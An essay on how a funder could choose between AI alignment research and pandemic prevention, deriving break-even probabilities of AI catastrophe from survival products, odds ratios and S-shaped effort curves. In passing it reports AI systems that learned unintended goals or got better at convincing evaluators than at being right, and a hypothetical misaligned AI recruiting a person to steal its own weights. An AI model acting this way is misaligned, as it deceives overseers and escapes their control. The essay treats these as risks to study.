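# Break-even misalignment probabilities between AI safety and pandemic prevention

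## The two risks and the choice between them

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Researchers who study such catastrophes worry especially about artificial intelligence that pursues goals nobody intended and about engineered pandemics. Foundations, governments and individual scientists put money and labour into preventing both. How they should divide the next dollar or working year depends on how likely each catastrophe is and on how much the extra work would help prevent it.

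People disagree about all of this, especially about AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy as putting the risk at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks a catastrophe from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A funder doesn't have to settle that disagreement before she gives her money away. She can work out how high the probability of an AI catastrophe would have to be for AI safety work to be as good a purchase as pandemic prevention. This is the break-even probability. If her own estimate is far above or below it, she can choose between the two without a precise figure.

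Suppose this funder has another million dollars to give to either alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or pandemic prevention. Both fields already have money, so she cares about marginal work, meaning what one more unit of money or labour achieves given what others already do.

If spent on alignment, the million might pay for interpretability research, in which researchers examine an AI system's internal components for signs of behaviour its developers did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretability among the ways of catching misalignment early in development.

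On the pandemic side, the funder's $1 million might go to the small office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reported that the office had three people and cost under $1 million a year. At that time, the funder's money would have more than doubled the office's budget for a year. The US federal government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, and another $1 million would have increased that by less than 0.01%.

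### Misaligned AI and engineered pandemics

An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. This can happen without anyone meaning harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training was indistinguishable from learning to collect coins. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

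Neither experiment hurt anyone, but the worry is about far more capable systems that people can no longer correct or switch off. Bengio and colleagues write that this would require a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. Some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. The misalignment probability, p, is the chance that AI systems pursuing unintended goals cause an existential catastrophe in the period considered.

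The pandemic probability, q, is the chance that a pandemic, mainly an engineered one, does so in the same period. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give good reasons to doubt that a natural disease would cause human extinction, although such diseases have killed on an enormous scale. To do that, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade every countermeasure, and there is often an evolutionary trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how easily it spreads. No existing disease combines the worst of these traits, but each trait exists in some disease. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and the influenza of 1918 reached virtually every human community. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that biotechnology could combine such traits in one pathogen. The people who do this might work for a state weapons programme or belong to a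 group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought biological weapons in order to cause extinction.

Forecasts show the same pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated catastrophic risks. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range political and economic questions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for the period to 2100. They put the chance of a pathogen killing over a tenth of humanity within five years at 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones. For extinction the order reversed, with 0.0018% for natural pathogens and 0.01% for engineered ones. These are guesses about unprecedented events, over a much longer period than the superforecasters' record covers. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if design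 matters most for the most severe outcomes.

### The size of a risk and what the next dollar does about it

Extra money can do more good against a smaller risk than a larger one. In the same tournament, superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. Yet when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. The only exception was in the superforecasters' closing survey, which asked about allocating $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks. There, they gave the largest share to nuclear weapons.

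Hadshar suggests that the forecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin. That is plausible, but they may instead have cared more about extinction when they divided the money. The same superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat the two quantities separately. They divide the cost of a measure by the product of three numbers: the expected number of events of a given kind in a century, the life-years each would destroy, and the fraction of the risk the spending removes. They assume that spending about $250 billion to bring the world's health systems up to minimum standards would remove 20% of the risk from ordinary biological threats but only 1% of the risk from existential ones, because whoever designed a weapon that posed an existential threat would probably design it to defeat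 medical countermeasures.

The gain from reducing a risk depends on both the size of the risk and the fraction removed. Attendees at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 2% for human extinction by an engineered pandemic before 2100. Removing 1% of that risk would raise the chance of survival by 1 in 5,000. Their estimate for natural pandemics was 0.05%, and removing 1% of that would raise it by only 1 in 200,000. But if the money could remove 20% of the natural risk, the gain would be 1 in 10,000, half the gain from removing 1% of the engineered risk.

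To value her single million, the funder still needs to know what fraction of the risk it would remove. Dividing the gain by 250,000 would not show this, because it assumes that every million in the programme does equally well. A million for an office of three people probably has a very different effect from the last million spent on a worldwide health programme.

Once she has settled that fraction and q, the value of the pandemic grant is fixed, but the value of the alignment grant still depends on p. If p is close to zero, even excellent alignment research has almost no risk to remove, so the pandemic grant is worth more. As p rises, the alignment grant gains value until the two are equal, which is the break-even point. There may be a second break-even point at a much higher p, if a p that high means the situation is close to hopeless and extra work no longer helps.

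### Keeping p and q comparable

The comparison only works if p and q measure the same kind of thing. Published estimates often don't, because they were made for other purposes.

Both probabilities have to cover the same years. The superforecasters' median for human extinction through AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so comparing the 2050 figure with a pandemic figure for 2100 would understate the AI risk by a factor of about 13. Treating a conditional estimate as unconditional causes a similar error. In the tournament's closing survey, superforecasters raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1% when the organisers told them to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can fully stand in for human labour) would exist by 2070. The funder needs the estimate made without that assumption, or she has to multiply the conditional estimate by the chance that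 the assumption holds.

Both must also refer to the same outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to a review of his book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. The exact definition remains disputed. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), for instance, discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. The bigger problem for the funder is that many estimates use a different outcome. Axios notes that some people use "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for an AI catastrophe estimate, to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A researcher from the think tank RAND says in Scientific American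 that his team asked only whether AI could wipe out the entire species.

The comparison between the two causes depends on which outcomes are counted. A pandemic can destroy humanity's future by killing everyone or by causing an unrecoverable collapse. Misaligned AI could do either, or it could leave people alive but permanently powerless. Counting only extinctions therefore probably leaves out more of p than of q.

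The tournament shows what happens when someone mixes outcomes, because its organisers asked about two of them separately. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the project, explains the split: "extinction risk" for the end of humanity, and "catastrophic risk" for the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the superforecasters' medians, with the ratios worked out from them:

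| Outcome by 2100 | AI | Engineered pathogens | AI risk divided by pathogen risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |

AI is the larger risk on both rows. But if the funder compares the extinction figure for AI, 0.38%, with the catastrophe figure for pathogens, 0.8%, the pandemic risk looks about twice as large as the AI risk. If she believes that a million dollars removes the same fraction of either risk, she will then fund pandemic prevention, although comparing figures from the same row would have led her to fund alignment. The opposite mistake, comparing AI catastrophe with pathogen extinction, would make the AI risk look 213 times as large as the pandemic risk.

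Finally, no catastrophe may count under both p and q. The difficult cases involve both an AI and a pathogen. If people use AI to make a pathogen and the pandemic destroys humanity's future, the catastrophe counts under q. If a misaligned AI uses a pathogen as a weapon, the catastrophe counts under p, even though some pandemic defences might have helped.

AI researchers already draw this distinction. Bengio and colleagues treat AI-assisted biological weapons as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who bears the main responsibility, the human using the tool or the AI system itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts them by which actor has bad intent, because stopping a bad human takes different measures from stopping a bad AI. That reason matters most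 to a funder. If a terrorist's AI does exactly what he asks, alignment research has not failed. Safeguards that make a chatbot refuse to help him would lower q, even if an AI company builds them.

Some cases involve both misalignment and misuse. For example, Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own model weights, the learned numbers that make up the system. The funder can count such a case once, classifying it by whose goal the catastrophe served.

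Published figures may not separate the two risks this way. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post connected with the research group Convergence Analysis, examines Ord's estimate for "unaligned" AI without establishing whether it includes deliberate misuse. The same problem affects pandemic estimates. Williams, also writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to explain why the tournament's experts gave higher overall pandemic risks than the superforecasters while roughly agreeing with them about laboratory leaks and bioweapons. She suggests, among other explanations, that the experts had further routes in mind, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. If so, part of their pandemic figure belongs under p.

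Some AI catastrophes involve neither a pandemic nor misalignment. For example, a dictator could make his rule permanent using AI that pursues exactly the goals he gave it. Many p(doom) figures presumably include such cases, so they overstate p as defined here.

A grant can affect both risks, even though each catastrophe counts toward only one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably follows human goals can also follow a murderer's. If they are right, some alignment grants lower p but raise q a little, and the funder should subtract the harm from the higher q from the value of the grant.

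### The running example

From here on, q is 1 in 30, or about 3.3%, Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics over the hundred years from 2020. Ord defines existential catastrophe broadly, so p has to cover the same century and the same outcomes. His estimate is high compared with the superforecasters' 0.01%, even allowing for the fact that they estimated only extinction. A reader who prefers a lower q can substitute it and follow the same steps. The misalignment probability p can take any value from zero to one.

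Value here means only the chance that humanity keeps its long-term future. A grant that prevents a pandemic on the scale of 1918 therefore counts only if it also makes an existential catastrophe less likely, even though it saves tens of millions of lives. This puts pandemic prevention at a disadvantage because, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out, much of the work against the worst diseases also helps against lesser ones. A funder who cares about those lives for their own sake would want a higher p before choosing alignment. The narrower measure gives each grant a single number, the amount by which one more million dollars raises the chance that humanity keeps its future.

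## Writing the comparison and finding the lower break-even

Suppose for now that misaligned AI and pandemics are the only things that could destroy humanity's long-term future. Humanity keeps that future if it avoids both. Its chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe is 1 − p, and its chance of avoiding a pandemic catastrophe is 1 − q. If the two risks are independent, meaning that news about one would not change the funder's estimate of the other, she can multiply these chances:

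chance of surviving both = (1 − p) × (1 − q)

With p at 10% and q at 1 in 30, this comes to 87%. Nuclear war and other independent risks would add factors to the product, but those factors are the same whichever grant she makes, so they don't affect her choice.

If an alignment grant lowers p by a small amount a, it raises the chance of surviving both risks by a × (1 − q). If a pandemic grant lowers q by a small amount b, it raises that chance by b × (1 − p). Each gain depends on the other risk because preventing one catastrophe only helps if the other doesn't happen. If p were 90%, humanity would still have a 90% chance of losing its future to AI even if the pandemic grant prevented a catastrophe.

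The pandemic grant is better when b × (1 − p) is larger than a × (1 − q). Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × (1 − q) puts everything about each risk on its own side:

b / (1 − q) > a / (1 − p)

So the funder should divide the percentage points of risk that each grant removes by the chance of surviving that risk, and choose the grant with the larger result.

### Why the deadlier risk gets extra weight

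Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, derive this rule for any number of independent risks. They call the amount that a given sum of money adds to the chance of surviving a risk its "addressability". They divide the current chance of survival by the addressability to get the risk's "complacency", so named because a high value means that the risk needs less attention. The best risk to spend on first is the one with the lowest complacency. This is the same ranking as above, with the fraction inverted.

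The rule can favour a project that looks less effective. In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The second adds eight times as many percentage points, but the first is better because it raises the chance of surviving both to 3.6%, compared with 3.2% for the second. The two chances are multiplied together, and the first project more than doubles one of them, while the second only doubles the other.

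Elga and colleagues also work out how to divide a large budget, assuming that half the money buys half the improvement. Here, their formula puts 60% of the budget into the first project and 40% into the second, which gives a 3.9% chance of surviving both risks. Splitting the money is better than funding only one project because improving the odds of surviving one risk makes the other relatively more urgent. A million dollars hardly changes p or q, so this funder has no such reason to split her grant.

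People don't seem to follow the rule by instinct. Elga and colleagues asked Americans on an online research platform to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk, and to divide $100 million among three possible disasters. Each participant saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. In the first experiment, 783 people passed an attention check and each worked through six problems from a pool of 120.

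The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. They did better at favouring the disasters that money could do most about, a property called addressability. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule of thumb to the participants' answers, with one weight for the chance of survival and another for addressability. These weights were 0.97 and 2.39, compared with 3.63 and 2.98 when the same rule was fitted to the correct answers. The participants therefore gave addressability about 80% of the weight it should have had, and the chance of survival only about 27%.

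The first experiment described disasters by the chance that they would happen, and this wording may have been the problem. In a second experiment, 797 new participants saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each of those chances, which is nearly the whole calculation. Neither change helped, and the extra number may have confused people, because 59% of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

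The participants were members of the public working on invented problems, and Elga and colleagues recommend repeating the study with policymakers. They also admit that returns in real life are rarely linear. Still, they make a good practical suggestion for funders, which is to compare whole plans by the total risk that remains under each, rather than comparing projects one at a time by the risk each removes.

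### How much the correction matters

The problems in the experiments also involved extreme risks. A computer generated them, drawing the chances of survival from between 1% and 99%. When Elga presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025, Vasco Grilo commented that one of its examples gave humanity less than a 0.08% chance of surviving all three disasters. Grilo thinks the real chance of surviving the near future is close to 100%, and that ordinary addition works well enough in that case.

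His argument follows from the formulas above. If p and q are both at most 10%, then 1 − p and 1 − q both lie between 0.9 and 1. Dividing by them changes little, so the gain from each grant is close to the number of percentage points of risk it removes. Elga agreed, and said that a small improvement to a 90% chance of humanity surviving one risk is worth 10% more than an equal improvement to a 99% chance of it surviving another, or about 24% more if the first chance is 80%.

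In the running example, where q is 1 in 30, taking a point off p is worth 7% more than taking a point off q if p is 10%, and 21% more if p is 20%. It is worth nearly twice as much if p is 50%, and nearly ten times as much if p is 90%. A funder who puts p below 10% could therefore skip the correction unless the two grants were almost equal, but someone with Yampolskiy's view of AI would need to make it.

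Jonas Moss works through a case of the second kind in *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*. Someone is choosing between careers in AI safety, pandemic prevention and asteroid defence. The chance of the world ending is 90% from AI, 10% from a biological catastrophe and 1% from an asteroid. These chances can add up to more than 100% because the events are independent and more than one could happen. The person is good at stopping viruses and asteroids but not so good at "making humans lovable for AIs", so it seems natural to choose pandemic prevention or asteroid defence.

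The chance of surviving all three risks is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.99, or 8.9%. If an AI safety career lowers the AI risk by d, the first factor rises to 0.1 + d, so the chance of survival grows by a factor of 1 + d/0.1. A pandemic career that lowers its own risk by d raises the chance of survival by a factor of only 1 + d/0.9. To do equally well, a pandemic career has to remove nine times as many percentage points of risk as the AI career, and an asteroid career has to remove 9.9 times as many.

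The biological risk is only a ninth as large as the AI risk, so to remove nine times as many points, the pandemic worker would have to remove a fraction of her risk 81 times as large as the fraction the AI safety worker removes from his. To find the break-even probability, a funder has to decide whether the number of points removed or the fraction removed stays the same as p changes.

### The break-even formula

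A fixed fraction is a more natural measure of how much risk each grant removes than a fixed number of percentage points, because the funder wants to know what happens to the alignment grant as p varies, and the grant can't remove more risk than there is. Suppose a new safety test would catch one in every thousand AI systems that would otherwise have caused a catastrophe. It would then remove a thousandth of p whether p was 1% or 50%. Real work may not fit this assumption exactly, and if each risk responds to effort along an S-shaped curve, the fraction will depend on how large the risk is. But the assumption is simple, and it is reasonable for low and moderate values of p.

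Let the alignment grant remove a fraction f of the AI risk, and let the pandemic grant remove a fraction g of the pandemic risk. These fractions are the proportional tractability of the two causes. The alignment grant lowers p by f × p, and the pandemic grant lowers q by g × q. Putting these amounts into the earlier comparison, the pandemic grant is better when

g × q / (1 − q) > f × p / (1 − p)

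The expression p / (1 − p) is the odds of an AI catastrophe, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 1 in 30 corresponds to odds of 1 to 29. Let R, the tractability ratio, be g divided by f. If R is 3, the pandemic grant removes three times as large a fraction of its risk as the alignment grant does. Dividing both sides by f leaves a short rule:

pandemic work is better when the odds of p are less than R × the odds of q

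The lower break-even is the value of p at which the two sides are equal. With q at 1 in 30 and R at 3, the break-even odds are 3 to 29. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both, which here gives 3/32, or 9.4%. In general:

break-even p = R × q / (1 − q + R × q)

The table gives the result for Ord's q and for a lower one.

| Tractability ratio (R) | Break-even p if q is 1 in 30 | Break-even p if q is 1 in 100 |
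|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 25.6% | 9.2% |

When R is 1, the two grants remove equal fractions, so the break-even is q and the larger risk is the better one to work on. When q and R × q are both small, the break-even is close to R × q, but this approximation gets worse as they grow. With a q of 1 in 30, it gives 33% instead of 25.6% for an R of 10, and 100% instead of 51% for an R of 30.

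A person's q affects the break-even about as much as her R does. Someone who accepts Ord's q and thinks pandemic work is three times as tractable as AI safety work has almost the same break-even as someone who puts q at 1 in 100 and thinks pandemic work is ten times as tractable. They could give the same advice about any particular p despite disagreeing about both q and R.

*A critique of The Precipice*, a response to Ord's book by four participants in an essay challenge, also compares probabilities instead of odds. As an illustration, they suppose that AI has a 1 in 6 chance of causing extinction and asteroids a 1 in 100,000 chance. They conclude that eliminating the AI risk would be at least 17,000 times as valuable as eliminating the asteroid risk, which is not far from the odds ratio of 20,000. The shortcut fails badly when one of the risks is high, as in Moss's example, where the AI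 risk is nine times the biological risk by probability but 81 times by odds.

### Why a low p shrinks AI safety's lead

For the funder's own grant, suppose that a million dollars removes 1 part in 100,000 of the AI risk or 3 parts in 100,000 of the pandemic risk. These fractions are invented, but only their ratio affects which grant is better. With q at 1 in 30, this is how much each grant would add to humanity's chance of keeping its future:

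| p | Gain from alignment grant (chances in 10 million) | Gain from pandemic grant (chances in 10 million) | Alignment gain divided by pandemic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9.4% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 20% | 19.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 48.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |

At 20%, the alignment grant is worth more than twice as much as the pandemic grant. If the funder then hears a convincing argument that p is only 5%, the pandemic grant becomes the more valuable one. Most of the change comes from the alignment grant, which loses three quarters of its value because the risk it addresses is three quarters smaller. The pandemic grant's value rises a little, from 8.0 to 9.5, because humanity is more likely to survive AI and so has more to lose from a pandemic.

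The last column is proportional to the odds of p. When p is small, the odds nearly equal p, so if p becomes ten times smaller, AI safety's relative lead becomes about ten times smaller.

At higher values of p, the second effect is larger. Between a p of 50% and a p of 90%, the alignment grant's gain less than doubles, but the pandemic grant's gain falls by four fifths, because preventing a pandemic does little good in a world that AI will probably ruin. The ratio rises from about 10 to 87. Under the fixed-fraction assumption, it keeps rising as p approaches 100%, so there is no upper break-even. This assumption is the least believable part of the model, since it implies that alignment work removes the same fraction of a 99% risk as of a 5% risk.

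The lower break-even is much harder to rule out, because the formula gives a value above zero for any positive q and R. With Ord's q, a funder who thinks alignment research is a hundred times as tractable as pandemic prevention has a break-even of about 0.03%, and she should still switch to pandemic prevention if her p falls below that.

### Mixing fractions and percentage points

The easiest mistake with the formula is to put in the wrong kind of number. Suppose an adviser tells the funder that pandemic work is "twice as effective" as alignment work. The adviser might mean that pandemic work removes twice as large a fraction of pandemic risk as alignment work removes of misalignment risk. R is then 2, and if q is 1 in 30, the break-even is 6.5%.

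He might also mean that pandemic work removes twice as many percentage points, whatever p is. Then b is 2 × a, and R isn't needed. Under the original comparison, the grants are equal when 2 / (1 − q) equals 1 / (1 − p). So 1 − p is half of 1 − q, or 48.3%, and the break-even is about 52%. The two readings of the same two words give break-evens of 6.5% and 52%, and most of the p(doom) figures that people argue about lie between them.

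The arithmetic behind the 52% is correct, but it assumes that the alignment grant removes the same amount of risk whatever p is, and it is hard to see why anyone would believe that. In the table above, the grant removes 5 chances in 10 million when p is 5%. To remove that many when p is 0.5%, it would have to remove ten times the fraction of the risk. If p were only 1 in 10 million, it would have to remove five times as much risk as existed.

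Estimates in points are still useful when they refer to one particular p. Suppose the adviser has studied both grants on the assumption that p is 10% and found that the pandemic grant removes twice as many points as the alignment grant. To get R, the funder multiplies his 2 by p and divides by q. Here q is a third of p, so R is 6. The break-even is then 17%, and since her p of 10% is lower, she should choose the pandemic grant. If she had used 2 as R, she would have got a break-even of 6.5% and chosen alignment.

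She can check this without the formula. When p is 10%, a percentage point off p is worth only 7% more than a point off q, which is too little to offset the pandemic grant removing twice as many points. This check is useful whenever someone says a grant cuts a risk "by 1%", because that could mean cutting a 10% risk to 9% or to 9.9%, and the first reduction is ten times as large.

### How precisely the funder needs to know p

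This precision might seem unnecessary if almost any plausible p gives the same answer. The LessWrong writer harsimony argues roughly this in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*. The post claims that a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century would make AI the most important existential risk, since nuclear war, pandemics and the other dangers all seem to be below 1%. Priorities would then depend little on where p lies between 1% and 99%.

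The claim holds for the choice between AI and pandemics if the break-even given by the formula is no higher than 1%. If q is 0.1%, R can be as high as about 10, so harsimony's conclusion would hold even if pandemic work were much more tractable than alignment work. If q is exactly 1%, R can't be more than 1. With Ord's q of 1 in 30, R would have to be below 0.3, meaning that pandemic work removes less than a third as large a fraction of its risk as alignment work does. A funder who accepts Ord's figure and thinks the two causes are equally tractable has a break-even of 3.3%, so her choice depends on whether p is 2% or 5%.

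harsimony's conclusion therefore depends on a low estimate of the pandemic risk and on an unstated view about tractability. One of the commenters saw the second problem and pointed out that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on. harsimony agreed, and didn't know of any work that tried to estimate how much different projects reduce the risk. The commenter also doubted the first premise. He asked why the other risks should be below 1%, and suspected that harsimony wasn't counting the collapse of civilisation as existential.

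Prioritisation researcher Carl Shulman raised a broader objection. He said he would rather have robust, widely credible values of p than billions of dollars for reducing risk. He argued that funders need these values to set budgets and to decide how much expected impact to require from projects across different causes. He also thought that p can determine whether an action is good or bad. For example, a government deciding whether to race for advanced AI has to weigh the chance of an accidental catastrophe against the harm if someone else gets there first.

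In replying to Shulman, harsimony argued that a fall in p from 10% to 1% is as good as a fall from 99% to 90% because both make the expected value of the future ten times larger. The survival product shows that only the second does, by raising the chance of surviving AI from 1% to 10%. The first raises that chance from 90% to 99%, which increases the expected value by only a tenth. The two falls are still equally valuable when considered alone, because each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival. But the starting value of p matters a great deal when the funder compares them with pandemic work, which is worth ninety times as much when the chance of surviving AI is 90% as when it is 1%.

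Shulman's objection didn't satisfy everyone either. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks which actions depend on p and where the thresholds are. It also asks whether it is enough to know if p is above or below some number, or if one needs to know its order of magnitude. Its example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10% without any obvious change in what he recommended.

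A funder choosing between these two grants needs only one threshold, the break-even. Suppose that Carlsmith's figures covered the same century and outcomes as a q of 1 in 30. If R is 1, both his old and new estimates favour alignment, so the update doesn't change the choice. If R is 3, the break-even of 9.4% falls between them, so the update reverses the choice. If R is 5, the break-even is 14.7%, and his new estimate of "more than 10%" is too imprecise to settle the choice.

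But a reversal near the break-even matters little, because the two grants do equally well at the break-even and almost equally well close to it. Suppose a funder with an R of 3 believes that p is 11% and gives to alignment. If p is really 8%, her grant achieves 84% of what the pandemic grant would have, but if p is really 1%, it achieves only 10%. She should worry more about being wrong by a factor of ten than by three percentage points. On a grant of one million dollars, the 16% she might lose through a small error wouldn't pay for much research into p, but it could for a foundation or government with billions to spend. This may be part of why Shulman and harsimony see the matter so differently.

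The commenter who raised tractability thought that precision beyond the order of magnitude probably doesn't matter, and harsimony accepted this as a better way of putting the claim. This is sensible, but it gives up quite a lot of precision. The range from 1% to 99% covers two orders of magnitude, and people disagree about which of them is right. *Critical review of The Precipice* also argues for accuracy, because people should divide their efforts very differently if one risk is a hundred times as large as another than if the two are about equal.

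An honest estimate of p may not be precise enough for a close decision. According to the post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, it isn't useful to state p more precisely than one's beliefs justify, and most people would do better to give a range. With a break-even of 9.4%, a range of 15% to 40% favours alignment, a range of 1% to 5% favours pandemic prevention, and a range of 5% to 20% leaves the question open.

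The break-even is only as precise as q. Ord warns that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes. If his 1 in 30 could as easily be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, an R of 3 puts the break-even anywhere from 2.9% to 25%. A funder who thinks p is about 15% won't settle her choice by working out whether it is 14% or 16%, so she would do better to find out more about pandemics.

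## Checking whether a very high estimate reverses the ranking

So far, a higher p has always made the alignment grant look better, but many people suspect that this stops being true near the top of the range. They reason that if misaligned AI is almost certain to destroy humanity's future, another million dollars of research probably won't prevent it, so the funder might as well spend the money on something that can still work, such as pandemic prevention. If they are right, there is an upper break-even, a value of p above which pandemic prevention is again worth more, and someone who puts p at 97% should make the same grant as someone who puts it at 2%.

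This argument is correct about the alignment grant, which does little good when doom is nearly certain. But under the survival-product rule, the pandemic grant also does little good in that case. Its value falls by nine tenths when p rises from 50% to 95%.

In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, the slides for a 2023 talk, Garfinkel quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on a similar feeling. Feynman remembered sitting in a New York restaurant after Hiroshima, thinking about how much of the city such a bomb would flatten. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy to bother. But if the city really is doomed, building a hospital instead is no better.

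The funder therefore needs to know which grant loses value faster as p approaches 100%. The alignment grant loses no value under the fixed-fraction assumption, but that assumption is hard to believe when p is so high. So the argument from doom is worth testing under a more realistic assumption.

### An S-shaped response to effort

A graph of the probability of an AI catastrophe against the total amount of alignment work starts out nearly flat, just below 100%, because a bit more work changes almost nothing when people have done far too little. The line falls steeply in the middle, where a bit more work often prevents a catastrophe. Then it flattens out again near zero, because there is hardly any risk left to remove.

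The simplest curve with this shape is the logistic curve, on which each unit of work multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the same factor. Suppose a large research programme halves the odds. If p is 50%, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2 and p falls to 33%, a drop of 17 percentage points. If p is 99%, the odds fall from 99:1 to 49.5:1 and p falls to 98%, a drop of only 1 point.

A million dollars has a much smaller effect. If it lowers the odds by a small fraction s, it lowers the probability p by about s × p × (1 − p). With s at 1 in 100,000, p falls by about 25 in 10 million if it starts at 50%, and by about 9 in 10 million if it starts at 10% or 90%.

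Suppose the pandemic risk follows a logistic curve too. The steepness ratio, K, is the fraction by which the pandemic grant lowers the odds of a pandemic catastrophe, divided by the fraction by which the alignment grant lowers the odds of an AI catastrophe. It does the job that R did before. The two grants then add these amounts to humanity's chance of keeping its future:

alignment gain = s × p × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

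pandemic gain = K × s × q × (1 − q) × (1 − p)

The alignment and pandemic gains both contain the factor (1 − p). It comes from the flattening of the curve near 100% in the alignment gain, and from the survival-product rule in the pandemic gain. When the funder divides the alignment gain by the pandemic gain, this factor cancels, along with s and (1 − q), and leaves p / (K × q). Alignment work is therefore better whenever p is more than K × q, however high p is, and pandemic work is better when p is less. If K is 3 and q is 1 in 30, the only break-even is 10%, close to the 9.4% found with an R of 3.

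The table gives both gains as chances in 10 million, with s set to 1 in 100,000. The relative lead is the alignment gain divided by the pandemic gain, and the absolute lead is the difference between them.

| p | Alignment gain | Pandemic gain | Relative lead | Absolute lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.5 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 8.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 15.5 | 7.7 | 2 | 7.7 |
| 55% | 23.9 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 19.6 |
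| 90% | 8.7 | 1.0 | 9 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

The relative lead keeps rising with p but never exceeds 10. With a fixed fraction, it would have reached 957 at a p of 99%. The S-shaped curve therefore makes a very high p much less favourable to alignment work, but it never reverses the choice. Only a very large K could reverse it. If K were above 30, K × q would exceed 1, and pandemic work would be better at any p.

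The absolute lead, however, is proportional to (1 − p) × (p − K × q), which is zero at p = 10%, highest at 55%, and zero again at 100%. I suspect people are noticing this decline above 55% when they say that near-certain doom leaves little for safety work to change. They are right, but it leaves even less for pandemic work to change.

The absolute lead still matters for judging how much a funder loses by choosing the wrong grant. That loss is 7.7 chances in 10 million whether p is 20% or 90%. At 99%, the better grant adds only about 1 chance in 10 million. With so little at stake, a benefit outside this measure, such as the lives a pandemic grant saves before an AI catastrophe, could easily determine which grant to choose.

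Someone can also recommend moving from AI to pandemics without thinking that AI is hopeless. In *Ajeya's quick takes* (2025), Ajeya Cotra suggests that a number of generalists, people good at things like operations, writing and conceptual research, should probably switch from AI safety to biosecurity. She bases this on how neglected biosecurity is. She puts existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and about 1–3% from biology. On the S-shaped curve, her advice is right if K is larger than p divided by q, which is between about 7 and 30 on her estimates. A K that large is a demanding claim about tractability, and a lower p would make her advice easier to defend.

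### Yudkowsky's logistic success curve

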